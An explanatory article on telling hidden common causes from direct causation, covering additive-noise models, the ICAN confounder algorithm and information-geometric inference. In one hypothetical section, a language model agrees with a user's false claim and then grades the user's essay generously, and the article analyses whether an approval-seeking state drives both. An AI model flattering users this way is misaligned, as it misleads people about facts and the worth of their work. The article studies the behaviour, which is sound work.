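# Telling a hidden common cause from direct causation, and what this can show about what drives an AI system's behaviour

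## Why can correlation not tell a common cause from direct causation?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen to one quantity if somebody changed another. It usually starts from a correlation, or more generally a statistical dependence, which means that the values of two measured quantities go together more often than they would by chance. The dependence may exist because one quantity influences the other, or because a third, unmeasured quantity influences both. Statisticians call this third quantity a hidden common cause, or latent confounder. A controlled experiment can usually show which explanation is correct, but some experiments are too expensive, harmful to people or physically impossible. Since about 1990, researchers have therefore developed methods for trying to distinguish the two explanations from passive observation. The early methods require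 measurements of other quantities besides the two in question, while others developed since the 2000s are intended to work with those two alone.

The question also arises for AI systems. A language model may show several behaviours that rise and fall together from one conversation to the next. An objective acquired in training might cause all of them, or one output might lead to another because the model reads its own earlier text. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

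### Causes as functions

A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, this is

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ (the "parents") are the direct causes of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it. The noise terms are independent of one another. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the model into a picture, the causal graph. The sign := marks an assignment, which runs one way only. The equation Y = 2X can be turned round into X = Y/2, but the assignment Y := 2X cannot, since it describes how Y would respond to a change in X and implies nothing about X responding to Y.

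An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x from outside and leaves the rest of the system as it is. In the model, this means replacing the variable's function with a constant. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, define causation by saying that X causes Y if the distribution of Y under do(x) differs from its distribution under do(x′) for some values x and x′. With more than two variables, X is a direct cause of Y if this still holds while the experimenter keeps all the others fixed, so whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. With only two variables, there is nothing else to hold fixed, so every cause is a direct cause.

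Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. Mooij and colleagues illustrate this with cars. One could look up what share of cars with a broken starter motor also have a flat battery, or one could destroy the starter motor of every car and then find the share with flat batteries. The first share is a conditional probability and the second is an interventional probability, and the two can differ.

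Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a biological example with made-up data. Two genes show the same strong positive correlation with a bodily trait. The first gene influences the trait, so knocking it out reduces the trait. The second only shares a common cause with the trait, so knocking it out does not affect the trait. Someone with only the two scatter plots could not predict which knock-out would reduce the trait.

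*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) defines C as a common cause of A and B if setting C changes A even while B is held fixed, and changes B even while A is held fixed. These conditions exclude a C that affects one variable only through the other.

### Where a dependence can come from

The link between dependence and causation goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Under his principle, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or a third event causes both. If a third event causes both, it "screens off" the two effects, meaning that they are independent of each other among cases where the common cause is present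 and among cases where it is absent.

Reichenbach's example was a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The food accounts for all of the excess, because the illnesses are independent among nights with bad food and among nights without it. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 0.88, so a common cause that explains the pattern over many nights may have played no part on a particular night.

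*Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (2016) splits the principle into two parts. The qualitative part is that two variables are independent if neither causes the other and they share no common cause. The quantitative part is the screening off, which holds only for a complete common cause, meaning all the shared influences taken together. If bad food and a contagious stagehand both matter, the illnesses remain somewhat dependent even when we know about the food.

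A correlation can also have other explanations, such as feedback, where each variable influences the other. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, warming melts sea ice, and because ice reflects sunlight, losing it causes more warming.

Selection can also produce a correlation, when two variables both influence a third and the third determines which cases enter the data. In the car example, suppose that 10% of cars have a flat battery and, independently, 10% have a broken starter motor. A mechanic sees only the cars that fail to start, which are 19% of the total. Among these, every car with a good battery has a broken starter, but only 10% of the cars with a flat battery do. The two faults are now strongly dependent, although neither causes the other and nothing causes both. The mechanic's data are accurate, but only for cars that fail to start. If she replaced the battery in all of those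 cars, 47% would start, whereas replacing the battery in every car, including those she never sees, would result in 90% starting.

Selection can be hard to distinguish from a common cause. Chen and colleagues point out that analysts are often sure a non-causal dependence exists without knowing whether selection or a common cause produced it. They show that one kind of two-headed arrow in the causal graph can represent either one or a mix of both.

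Dependence can also come from pooling groups that differ (a mixture). Two traits may be independent within each of two populations but correlated in the combined data because both are more common in one population. The group label then behaves algebraically like a common cause, but whether it actually is one depends on what the label stands for. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with higher sea levels tend to have higher bread prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this example, from the philosopher Elliott Sober, as a correlation in the sample with no stable probability distribution behind it, because yearly sea levels are not independent draws from the same distribution.

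Finally, two measures can overlap in what they count. A dart that lands in a small circle also lands in the larger circle around it, and this needs no causal explanation. More than one of these explanations can hold at once. Leaving aside feedback, selection and overlap, *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables* (Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, 2016) lists six possible structures for two variables: no link, a common cause alone, direct causation in either direction, and direct causation in either direction plus a common cause.

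### One table from several mechanisms

Two coins can show the difficulty. Coin A is fair, with values 0 and 1, and coin B copies A with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. Over many tosses, both are 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%.

In a second version, there is no arrow from A to B. A and B each independently copy a hidden fair coin C with probability q. They agree when both copy correctly or both fail, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.9 gives q ≈ 0.947. Because 0 and 1 play symmetrical roles, the four percentages are again exactly 45, 45, 5 and 5. A third version, in which B is the fair coin and A copies it with probability 0.9, gives the same figures.

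The three mechanisms differ once somebody intervenes:

| Mechanism | Observed chance that A = B | Chance of B = 1 under do(A = 1) | Chance of A = 1 under do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B causes A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden coin C causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the hidden-coin version, forcing A to 1 stops the hidden coin, C, from affecting A. The coin is still fair and B still copies it, so B equals 1 half the time. But in the data collected without forcing A, B equals 1 in 90% of the cases where A equals 1. Chen and colleagues call this gap between the observed and interventional distributions confounding bias.

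The same four percentages can come from a mixture of coin pairs, half drawn from one bag and half from another. The coins land independently, each showing 1 with probability 0.947 if the pair is from the first bag and 0.053 if it is from the second. This is the hidden-coin model with the bag in place of C.

Selection can also produce correlations. Suppose someone tosses two independent fair coins, A and B, and records every matching pair but only one mismatch in nine. Matches then make up 90% of the record. Selection can mislead experimenters too. If they force A to 1 before each toss of B but still apply the filter, B is 1 in 90% of the recorded pairs, exactly as if A caused B, although B is 1 in only half of all tosses. Mooij and colleagues warn that their definition of causation can mislead in this way when an analyst unknowingly applies it to selected data.

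### The general argument

The coins are no special case. Gilligan-Lee, Hart and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging directed causal discovery to detect latent common causes*, give a short argument that any model with an arrow from A to B has a twin without one. The original model consists of two assignments:

A := f(u_A) and B := g(A, u_B).

Substitute the first into the second, which gives B := g(f(u_A), u_B). Then give the quantity f(u_A) a new name, u′. The model now reads

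A := u′ and B := g(u′, u_B).

A and B now both depend on the unobserved u′, and no arrow runs from A to B. The two models are observationally equivalent, meaning that they generate the same distribution of A and B. They are not interventionally equivalent, because setting A changes B in the first model (provided g really depends on A) but not in the second.

The variable u′ is just A under another name, and Chen and colleagues would not count such a noise term as a common cause, because their definition requires that a common cause be something one could in principle set. But the hidden variable need not be a perfect copy of A. In the coin example, if A copies C with probability a, and B copies it with probability b, the model reproduces the original percentages whenever (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.8. At one end of this range, a = 1 and b = 0.9, which is the renamed model. In the middle, both are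 0.947. The data fit every point in the range equally well, and as a approaches 1, C gradually becomes identical to A.

The direction of causation is also undetermined. Mooij and colleagues show that, for continuous variables X and Y, each can be written as a function of the other and independent noise, so the existence of such a model doesn't rule out either direction. In the model where X causes Y, the noise can be Y's rank among the values that occur with the same X, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever X is, so it is independent of X, and X and the rank together determine Y. Exchanging the roles of X and Y gives a model for the other direction.

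More data would not help, because the rival models agree on the entire distribution of observations. In the coin example, assume there is no selection and no feedback. In the half of cases where A would have been 1 anyway, do(A = 1) changes nothing, so B is still 1 in 45% of all cases and 0 in 5%. In the other half, the observations put no limit on what B would do. The chance of B = 1 under do(A = 1) could therefore be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, a range that includes a strong positive effect of A, no effect and a slight negative one.

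Statisticians call a causal feature identifiable if the observed distribution and the stated assumptions together determine it. For two variables and no further assumptions, neither the direction of causation nor the presence of a hidden common cause is identifiable. *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables* (Spirtes, 1991) proves that certain patterns of independence among several measured variables establish that one causes another, even when there may be hidden variables. These results assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph rather than influences that happen to cancel out. With two variables, A and B, the only independence to test is the one between them. As Lee and Spekkens (2015) note in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, such tests can only distinguish structures in which the variables have some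 causal connection from those in which they have none.

Chalupka and colleagues name two ways around this problem, intervening and adding assumptions. A method that has only passive observations of two variables must add assumptions. It has to restrict the form of the functions and the noise, which can make some of the structures distinguishable. Many such restrictions would not help with the fair coins. Their table stays the same when A and B are swapped, so no rule that treats the two variables alike could find a direction in it.

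### An example with a language model

In a hypothetical study, a researcher collects many conversations in which a user first makes a false claim to a language model and later asks it to mark an essay. X is how much the model agrees with the claim, and Y is how generously it marks the essay. X and Y are positively correlated across conversations.

The essay comes after the first answer, so its mark cannot have influenced that answer, which also rules out feedback within a conversation. Two main explanations remain, and both may be true. An approval-seeking state inside the model, stronger in some conversations than in others, may raise both X and Y. Or the first answer may shape the second, because by the time the model marks the essay, its own agreement is part of its context, the text it works from. The researcher would also have to exclude less interesting explanations, such as a data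 set that pools a more flattering version of the model with a blunter one, or that contains only the conversations users chose to share.

Suppose agreement and generosity are each either present or absent, with the same percentages as the coins. The intervention do(X) then means replacing the model's first answer with an agreeing one in every case and changing nothing else. If the first answer drives the mark, 90% of the essays will receive a generous mark, compared with 50% if only the hidden state does. Correcting the model's answer to the false claim would also make its marking stricter in the first case, but would leave the marks as generous as before in the second.

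## How can additive noise reveal a cause or a hidden common cause?

Rival causal models can agree on every observation as long as the noise may enter them in any way at all. Many methods therefore restrict how it enters. In an additive-noise model (ANM), the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause:

Y = f(X) + N, where N is independent of X.

In an additive noise model, Y is a function of X plus a noise term N, which stands for every other influence on Y. Changing X shifts the whole distribution of Y up or down without altering its shape. A general structural causal model has no such limit, so its noise might scatter Y widely when X is large and hardly at all when X is small. In 2009, Patrik Hoyer and four co-authors proposed that the additive restriction could show which of two variables is the cause. His four co-authors also extended the idea to hidden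 common causes.

### Why the model usually fits in one direction only

Suppose that X lies between 0 and 10, and that Y = X² + N, with N equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. At every value of X, the possible values of Y span 2 units. An additive-noise model in the other direction would have to express X as a function g(Y) plus noise independent of Y. When Y is 4, X must lie between √3 and √5, a range of 0.50. When Y is 64, X must lie between √63 and √65, a range of only 0.13. Whatever function g we choose, X − g(Y) spreads about four times as widely at Y = 4 as at Y = 64, so it is not independent of Y. The additive-noise model therefore fits only from X to Y.

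A straight line can show the same asymmetry. Let X and N each be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let Y = X + N. The Y values span 1 unit at every X. But X can be anywhere from 0 to 1 when Y is 1, and only from 0 to 0.2 when Y is 0.2.

The asymmetry disappears if the function is linear and both X and N are Gaussian (normally distributed). If Y = X + N, and X and N are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, then we can also write X = Y/2 + N′, where N′ is a Gaussian with variance 0.5 that is independent of Y. Both models fit perfectly, so we couldn't choose between them however much data we had. This exception matters because linear models with Gaussian noise have long been standard in economics, sociology and psychology.

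Other exceptions exist, but they are rare. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) shows that the reverse model can fit only if the function f, the distribution of the cause and the distribution of the noise together satisfy a differential equation. The equation is third-order in the logarithm of the cause's density, so once f and the noise distribution are fixed, at most three numbers remain free in the cause's distribution, whereas an arbitrary distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom. An exception therefore requires the cause's distribution to match f and the noise closely, with no obvious reason why it should. Mooij and colleagues add that no exception is possible when f takes the same value at two points, as a U-shaped curve does.

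Additivity also depends on the scale of measurement. If noise adds to the logarithm of someone's income, it multiplies the income itself, so an additive-noise model that fits the logarithm will generally not fit the income. The more flexible post-nonlinear model allows for this by applying a one-to-one function to the sum f(X) + N.

The direction in which the model fits may not be the direction of causation. Y could cause X through a mechanism that happens to produce data of the form Y = f(X) + N. Mooij and colleagues think this is unlikely, because it would need a special combination of the distribution of Y and the mechanism from Y to X. They call the inference from fit to causal direction an empirical assumption, and say they cannot quantify how likely it is to be correct.

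### Testing both directions on data

The analyst first fits a curve that predicts the average of Y at each value of X, and another that predicts the average of X at each value of Y. Subtracting the predictions from the data gives two sets of residuals, which estimate the noise. The analyst then measures how strongly each set of residuals depends on the variable used for the prediction, and chooses the direction with the weaker dependence.

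Ordinary correlation is no use for the last step. A well-fitted curve leaves residuals that average zero everywhere, and such residuals are uncorrelated with the predictor even when their spread varies, as it does in the example with X². Hoyer and colleagues instead used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which can detect any kind of dependence. To compute it, one takes every pair of data points and scores how similar their X values are, using

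exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²),

where ℓ is typically the median distance between points. Identical values score 1, values one median distance apart score 0.37, and distant values score almost 0. One then scores the similarity of the residuals in the same way. If the two variables are independent, the two sets of scores are unrelated apart from chance variation. HSIC measures how far they vary together, after subtracting averages. Formally, it is a distance between the joint distribution and the distribution that the two variables would have if they were independent. With scores of this form, it is zero for the true distributions only if the variables are independent.

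With a limited sample, HSIC is never exactly zero. A statistical test converts it to a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much dependence by chance if the variables were independent. A small p-value, commonly below 0.05, leads the analyst to reject independence. But the residuals come from an estimated curve, and errors in the curve can make them depend on X even when the true noise does not. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theory for setting a threshold that accounts for this. They avoid the problem by assuming that the model holds in exactly one direction, so they only have to compare the two scores. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, they prove that a version of the procedure is consistent, meaning that its chance of choosing the right direction approaches 1 as the sample grows.

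To test the procedure on real data, Mooij and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of variables for which they had reason to believe they knew the cause. The pairs came from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. In one pair, the altitude of a weather station is the cause and its average temperature is the effect. They scored 95 of the pairs, leaving out five in which a variable had more than one dimension. Pairs from the same data set shared a total weight of one in the score, so four measures of mass from the same shellfish did not count as four independent successes.

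The original additive-noise method was among the best that Mooij and colleagues tried. It chose the right direction for 63 ± 10% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also ranked its decisions by confidence and computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The method's AUC was 0.74 ± 0.05, so its confidence scores carried some information. The researchers concluded that some methods can tell cause from effect in real data, but said they would need more pairs for statistically significant conclusions.

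The method did at least as well on simulated data that broke its assumptions, with noise that was not additive and measurement error added to both variables. Across the real and simulated data sets, the versions that used HSIC were right in 63% to 85% of cases. In one set of simulations, a hidden common cause also influenced X and Y, about as strongly as X influenced Y. But X still caused Y in every case, so these simulations only tested whether a common cause interferes with finding the direction. Mooij and colleagues explicitly do not claim that such methods can distinguish a pair linked only by a common cause from one in which X causes Y. Their procedure compares the two directions and has no output for the case where neither variable causes the other.

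### Adding a hidden variable to the model

Measurement error can turn a direct cause into a hidden common cause. *Identifiable Causal Inference with Noisy Treatment and No Side Information* (Pöllänen and Marttinen, 2023) gives the example of blood pressure. A person's long-term average pressure affects the stiffness of their arteries, but a doctor usually has only a single reading, which varies from moment to moment. The long-term average affects both the reading and the stiffness, so it is a hidden common cause of these two measurements.

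Measurement error can mislead a test of direction. The reading usually does not follow an additive-noise model with the arteries, even if the true pressure does so exactly. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) states that methods based on such models will generally fail to find the correct direction when the variables contain random measurement error. Simulations by Mooij and colleagues suggest that a small amount of error may do little harm.

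Janzing, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying confounders using additive noise models*, a paper they first presented in 2009, put the hidden variable into the model. Their model of a confounder with additive noise (CAN) is

X = u(T) + N_X and Y = v(T) + N_Y,

where T is the hidden common cause and the three quantities T, N_X and N_Y are independent of one another. The functions u and v may be curved. On a scatter plot, the points (u(T), v(T)) trace out a curve as T varies, and the noise moves each data point sideways by N_X and vertically by N_Y.

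Direct causation is a special case. If N_X is zero and u is invertible (each value of u(T) comes from only one value of T), then X determines T exactly, so Y is a function of X plus independent noise. This is the ordinary additive-noise model from X to Y. It can fail if u is not invertible. For example, if X = T² and Y = T + N_Y, and T can be positive or negative, then X has no noise but does not determine the sign of T, so Y cannot be a function of X plus independent noise.

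Janzing and colleagues turn this into a decision rule. After scaling X and Y to variance 1, they compare the variances of the two noise terms:

- If the noise in X is much smaller than the noise in Y, and u is invertible, they infer that X causes Y.
- If the noise in Y is much smaller than the noise in X, and v is invertible, they infer that Y causes X.
- If both noise terms are sizeable, they infer a hidden common cause.
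- If no CAN model fits, they draw no conclusion.

The last outcome will usually occur when X causes Y and a hidden variable also influences both. Suppose that X = T + N_X and Y = 2X + v(T) + N_Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 2T + v(T) + 2N_X + N_Y. N_X appears in the noise of both variables, so the noise terms are not independent and the model's assumptions fail. The rule can therefore distinguish a purely confounded pair from a purely causal one, but it is inconclusive for a pair that is both.

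The rule also departs from the definition of causation as a response to intervention. Under the rule, an extremely precise blood-pressure reading would count as a cause of stiff arteries, although tampering with the monitor would not affect anyone's arteries. Janzing and colleagues accept this because they see little reason to distinguish a quantity from a measurement that almost coincides with it. With a less precise monitor, the rule would indicate a common cause. This would be correct for the reading, but a doctor who took it to mean that blood pressure does not affect the arteries would be wrong.

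### How the slope separates the two noises

The rule uses the unobserved variances of N_X and N_Y. Janzing and colleagues show how to recover them when the curve bends and the noise is small. Their proof assumes that u and v are both invertible, which lets us relabel T so that X = T + N_X and Y = v(T) + N_Y. Let w be the inverse of v, so that w(y) is the horizontal position where the curve reaches height y.

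Now take all the data points at a single height y. Without noise, they would all lie at w(y). With noise, a point that N_Y has moved upwards must have started lower down the curve, and therefore at a different horizontal position. If the curve is nearly straight over such short distances, the starting position is about w(y) − w′(y)N_Y, where w′(y) is the slope of w, the horizontal distance that the curve covers for each unit of height. The horizontal noise then adds to this:

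X ≈ w(y) − w′(y)N_Y + N_X.

The approximation also requires that T be about equally common at neighbouring points on the curve. Both noise terms average zero, so the average of X at each height y is approximately w(y), which reveals the curve. The variance of X at that height is

Var(X | y) ≈ Var(N_X) + w′(y)² Var(N_Y).

The vertical noise adds more to the variance where w is steeper, while the horizontal noise adds the same amount everywhere. Measuring the variance at two heights where w has different slopes therefore gives two equations in two unknowns.

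Suppose that Var(X | y) is 0.20 at a height where the squared slope is 0.5, and 0.50 at a height where it is 2. Then

0.20 = Var(N_X) + 0.5 Var(N_Y)

0.50 = Var(N_X) + 2 Var(N_Y).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.30 = 1.5 Var(N_Y), so the noise in Y has variance 0.20 and the noise in X has variance 0.10.

If X directly caused Y, N_X would be zero and the variance would be proportional to the squared slope, rising from 0.20 to 0.80 between the two heights. If Y directly caused X, N_Y would be zero and the variance would stay at 0.20. The observed 0.50 lies between these two predictions. On a straight line, the slope is the same at every height, so the two equations would be identical and this calculation would give no answer.

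The same approach works for higher moments, such as the average cube of the noise, which reflects how lopsided its distribution is. Janzing and colleagues prove that n + 1 points with different slopes are enough to find the first n moments of both noise terms. Under their assumptions, the full set of moments determines the distributions.

These equations are all approximate. To control the errors, Janzing and colleagues imagine enlarging the curve while keeping the noise the same size, so that each short stretch looks straighter and T becomes more evenly spread along it. The errors shrink to zero as the curve grows without limit. But the argument doesn't prove that the observed distribution determines the model for a curve of fixed size. The researchers conjecture that it generally does, and leave the proof to future work.

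### When are the noises unequal enough?

In the worked example, the ratio of the two noise variances is 0.5, and the rule gives no definite answer for that value. Janzing and colleagues infer that X causes Y only when the ratio is far below 1, and that Y causes X only when it is far above 1, but they give no threshold. They explain that no mathematical rule determines when a variable and a noisy measurement of it should count as the same thing.

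A common cause seems the better reading, because a ratio of 0.5 is hardly "far below 1" and noise makes up 10% of the variance of X. In one of their simulations, Janzing and colleagues inferred that Y causes X from an estimated ratio of about 5. If a factor of 5 is enough, it would still be easy to construct harder cases, where an analyst has to decide whether a factor of 3 or 4 is enough too.

The same simulation shows that the estimated ratio can be far from the true one. According to the ranges the researchers print, the noise in X covered an interval nearly 11 times as wide as the noise in Y, so its variance was more than 100 times as large before X and Y were scaled. The researchers note that the estimated variances differed by less than the true ones. The conclusion may also depend on sample size, because a small sample cannot reveal a very small noise term. An ordinary additive-noise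 model from Y to X, with no hidden variable, also fitted the simulated data.

### Fitting the curve

Applying the rule requires estimating the curve and the value of T for each data point. Janzing and colleagues show that, even when the data come from a CAN model, this can't be done by drawing the curve that passes closest to the points and assigning each point to the nearest place on it.

The model requires T and both noises to be independent, but projecting each point onto the nearest place on the curve makes their estimates dependent. The line from a point to the nearest place on a smooth curve meets the curve at a right angle. Where the curve runs vertically, this line is horizontal, so all of the estimated noise is in X. The estimated N_Y is therefore small on such stretches and larger elsewhere, which makes it depend on T. Where the curve slopes diagonally, the right angle forces the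 two noise estimates to rise and fall together or to move in opposite directions.

In a simulated example, the nearest-point fit was closer to the data than the true values of T were, with a total distance from the points of 6.92 compared with 11.87. However, tests showed clear dependence among the fit's estimates. When the researchers chose the values of T to minimise dependence instead of distance, the tests no longer rejected independence.

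Their algorithm, ICAN (Identifying Confounders using Additive Noise Models), builds on this:

1. Scale X and Y to variance 1 and find an initial curve by the nearest-point method. This gives a stable starting point, since minimising dependence from the outset often results in very bad fits.
2. Hold the curve fixed and adjust the value of T for every data point to minimise the sum of three HSIC values: between N_X and N_Y, between N_X and T, and between N_Y and T.
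3. Test the three pairs for independence. If none of the tests rejects it, report the curve, the values of T and the ratio of the noise variances.
4. Otherwise, fit a new curve to the adjusted values of T and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, report that no CAN model fits.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues still described CAN as a state-of-the-art method in 2019, though they noted that the optimisation is computationally expensive.

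Janzing and colleagues tried the algorithm on three simulated data sets and one real one. High p-values in these results mean that the tests found no sign of dependence:

| Data | p-value, N_X and N_Y | p-value, N_X and T | p-value, N_Y and T | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated common cause | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.23 | Common cause |
| Simulated, very unequal noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Y causes X |
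| Simulated, noise depends on T | – | – | 0.00 | No CAN model fits |
| Air pressure at two stations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | Common cause |

The first data set had 200 points scattered around a randomly generated curve. The estimated values of T were close to the true ones, but in the opposite order. Direct causation did not fit. When the researchers predicted Y from X, the residuals clearly depended on X (p = 0.0015), and the scatter plot ruled out Y causing X. For the third data set, they broke the assumptions by letting the noise depend on T. The algorithm found no fit in five rounds and correctly returned no conclusion.

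The real data were 150 air-pressure readings from two automated weather stations in the United States in January 2000. The researchers expected time to be the common cause and hid the times of the readings from the algorithm. The tests rejected independence for all three pairs after the nearest-point step, but for none after the algorithm had minimised dependence. By then, the estimated values of T put the readings in almost exactly the right order.

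Recovering the order of 150 readings from two noisy records is impressive, but time is a strange common cause, because nobody can set it to a chosen value and it presumably stands in for the changing weather. The method also assumes that the data points are independent, whereas air pressure at one moment depends heavily on the pressure shortly before.

The p-values are hard to interpret. ICAN adjusts one value of T for each data point, so with 200 points it tunes 200 numbers, and it tunes them to reduce the same measure of dependence that it later tests. A p-value of 1.00 after this process is much weaker evidence than it would be for residuals from an ordinary regression. Extreme values of T can also produce large residuals that look independent. Janzing and colleagues guarded against this with a rule of thumb, stopping the optimiser after 5,000 iterations. The algorithm cannot make everything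 look independent, however, since it failed on the third data set.

Even a perfect fit would not identify T. Replacing T by −T, T³ or any other one-to-one relabelling, and changing u and v to match, gives exactly the same X and Y. The algorithm recovers where each data point lies along the curve, but it does not determine the units, direction or meaning of that position. In the weather data, the researchers recognised T as time only because they had the time stamps to compare it with. T might also summarise several causes in a single number. But if two hidden variables influence X and Y in different ways, the noise-free points can fill an area instead of a curve, and then the model with a single T is wrong.

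### Has the conjecture been proved?

Much of it has, in research on measurement error. If u is invertible, we can relabel T so that X = T + N_X, and the CAN model becomes

X = T + N_X and Y = v(T) + N_Y.

Econometricians call this the classical errors-in-variables model, where X is an imprecise measurement of T. *Nonparametric identification of the classical errors-in-variables model without side information* (Hu, Lewbel and Schennach, 2007) had already proved that the distribution of X and Y determines this model, apart from a narrow family of exceptions. The result requires v to be always increasing or always decreasing, so it covers the case in Janzing and colleagues' partial proof, but under different technical conditions and without needing the noise to be small.

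Schennach and Hu (2012), in *Nonparametric identification and semiparametric estimation of classical measurement error models*, extended the theorem to curves that rise and fall a finite number of times. Pöllänen and Marttinen restate it in full. The function v, the distribution of T and both noise distributions are identifiable unless v has the form

v(t) = a + b ln(e^(ct) + d).

When d is above zero, v is a curve that is nearly flat at one end and nearly straight and sloping at the other. Identification then fails only if T also has a distribution from one specific family and the noise in Y contains a component from another. When d is zero, v is a straight line, and identification fails only if T is Gaussian and at least one of the noise terms contains an independent Gaussian component. If T and both noise terms are Gaussian but v has neither of these forms, the model is identifiable.

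Among other conditions, the theorem requires that the Fourier transform of each noise distribution is never zero. It therefore does not cover the simulations that Janzing and colleagues ran, because they used noise spread evenly over an interval, and the Fourier transform of such noise crosses zero repeatedly.

*Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy, 2020) needs no such condition. It considers a signal with at least two components, each with independent noise added. For a CAN model, the signal is the pair (u(T), v(T)). The paper proves that the observed data determine the distributions of the signal and the noise, up to a constant that can move from one to the other. Assuming that the noise has mean zero removes this ambiguity. These distributions are exactly what Janzing and colleagues hoped to identify, because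 they treated two CAN models as equivalent if the noise distributions and the joint distribution of u(T) and v(T) were the same.

The theorem places two conditions on the signal. Its extreme values must be rarer than a Gaussian's, which is true of any quantity with fixed limits. Its components must also depend on each other in a way that, roughly speaking, leaves no independent noise inside the signal. Gassiat and colleagues show that this second condition holds when X = T + N_X and v is one-to-one over at least some stretch, provided T and v(T) each range over an interval. If neither u nor v is invertible, their theorem can still apply, but one has to check the second condition for the particular model. The conjecture therefore holds for broad classes of CAN models, including many with curves that double back on themselves.

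Identifiability assumes unlimited data, and estimates can improve very slowly as data is added. For signals with a smooth density, Gassiat and colleagues find that the error of even the best possible estimator shrinks as a power of log n / log log n, where n is the number of data points. This quantity rises only from 3.6 to 5.3 as n goes from a thousand to a million. The result doesn't carry over directly to a CAN model, because the signal there lies on a curve and has no such density. *Support and distribution inference from noisy data* (2023) builds on the same theorem to estimate the set of points where the signal can lie, which for a CAN model is the curve itself. Gassiat and colleagues left an efficient and stable implementation of their estimator to future work.

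All of these theorems compare one additive model with another. They do not rule out a model in which X causes Y directly with non-additive noise, and for continuous variables such a model always exists. In the worked example, the noise's effect on Y would have to change with X in just the right way to imitate two separate noise terms. An analyst who infers a common cause judges this less plausible than a hidden variable with additive noise.

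## How does information geometry find the cause when there is no noise?

Additive-noise methods compare the noise in the two directions, so they can't identify the cause if Y = f(X) exactly and f is invertible. Each variable then determines the other, so both directions fit perfectly and all the residuals are zero. A constant is independent of everything, so both directions pass the independence test. The rule for a confounder with additive noise also fails, because both of its noise variances are zero.

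*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) proposed information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) for noise-free data. The method uses where the data points lie along the curve, rather than how far they scatter around it. If X causes Y, the values of Y should bunch together where the curve is flat.

### Independence of cause and mechanism

IGCI assumes that if X causes Y, the distribution of the cause, P(X), contains no information about the mechanism, P(Y | X), and vice versa. For weather stations, the distribution of altitudes depends on where people chose to build them, while the mechanism linking altitude to temperature depends on how air cools with height. *Causal Inference* (2025) explains that, in practice, this independence means the mechanism stays the same when the distribution of the cause changes. Building more stations in the mountains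 would not change how temperature depends on altitude.

This is not statistical independence, because there is only one distribution and one mechanism. One way to define it uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that generates an object. P(X) and P(Y | X) are independent in this sense if knowing one does not allow a shorter description of the other. As Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) explain in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, it follows that if X causes Y, then, up to a constant,

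K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a practical method needs a substitute. IGCI uses a correlation.

### From the postulate to a rule

Suppose that X and Y both lie between 0 and 1, and that f rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. Let p(x) be the density of X and f′(x) the slope of f. IGCI's postulate is that if X causes Y, then

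∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx ≈ ∫ log f′(x) dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The left side is the average log slope at the data points, and the right side is the average over the whole interval. Their difference is the covariance between p(x) and log f′(x) when x is spread evenly over the interval. The postulate therefore means that the data have no tendency to gather where f is steep or where it is flat.

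The average slope of f must be 1, because f rises by 1 over an interval of length 1. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of the log slopes cannot exceed the log of the average slope, which is 0. It is below 0 unless f is a straight line. Under the postulate, the same holds for the average over the data:

C(X → Y) = ∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx ≤ 0.

The inverse function, g, turns Y back into X. Its slope at y = f(x) is 1/f′(x), so its log slope is −log f′(x). Averaging over the data gives C(Y → X) = −C(X → Y), which is zero or positive. But g also rises from 0 to 1, so its average log slope over the whole interval is zero or negative. Unless f is a straight line, the data must therefore lie disproportionately where g is steep.

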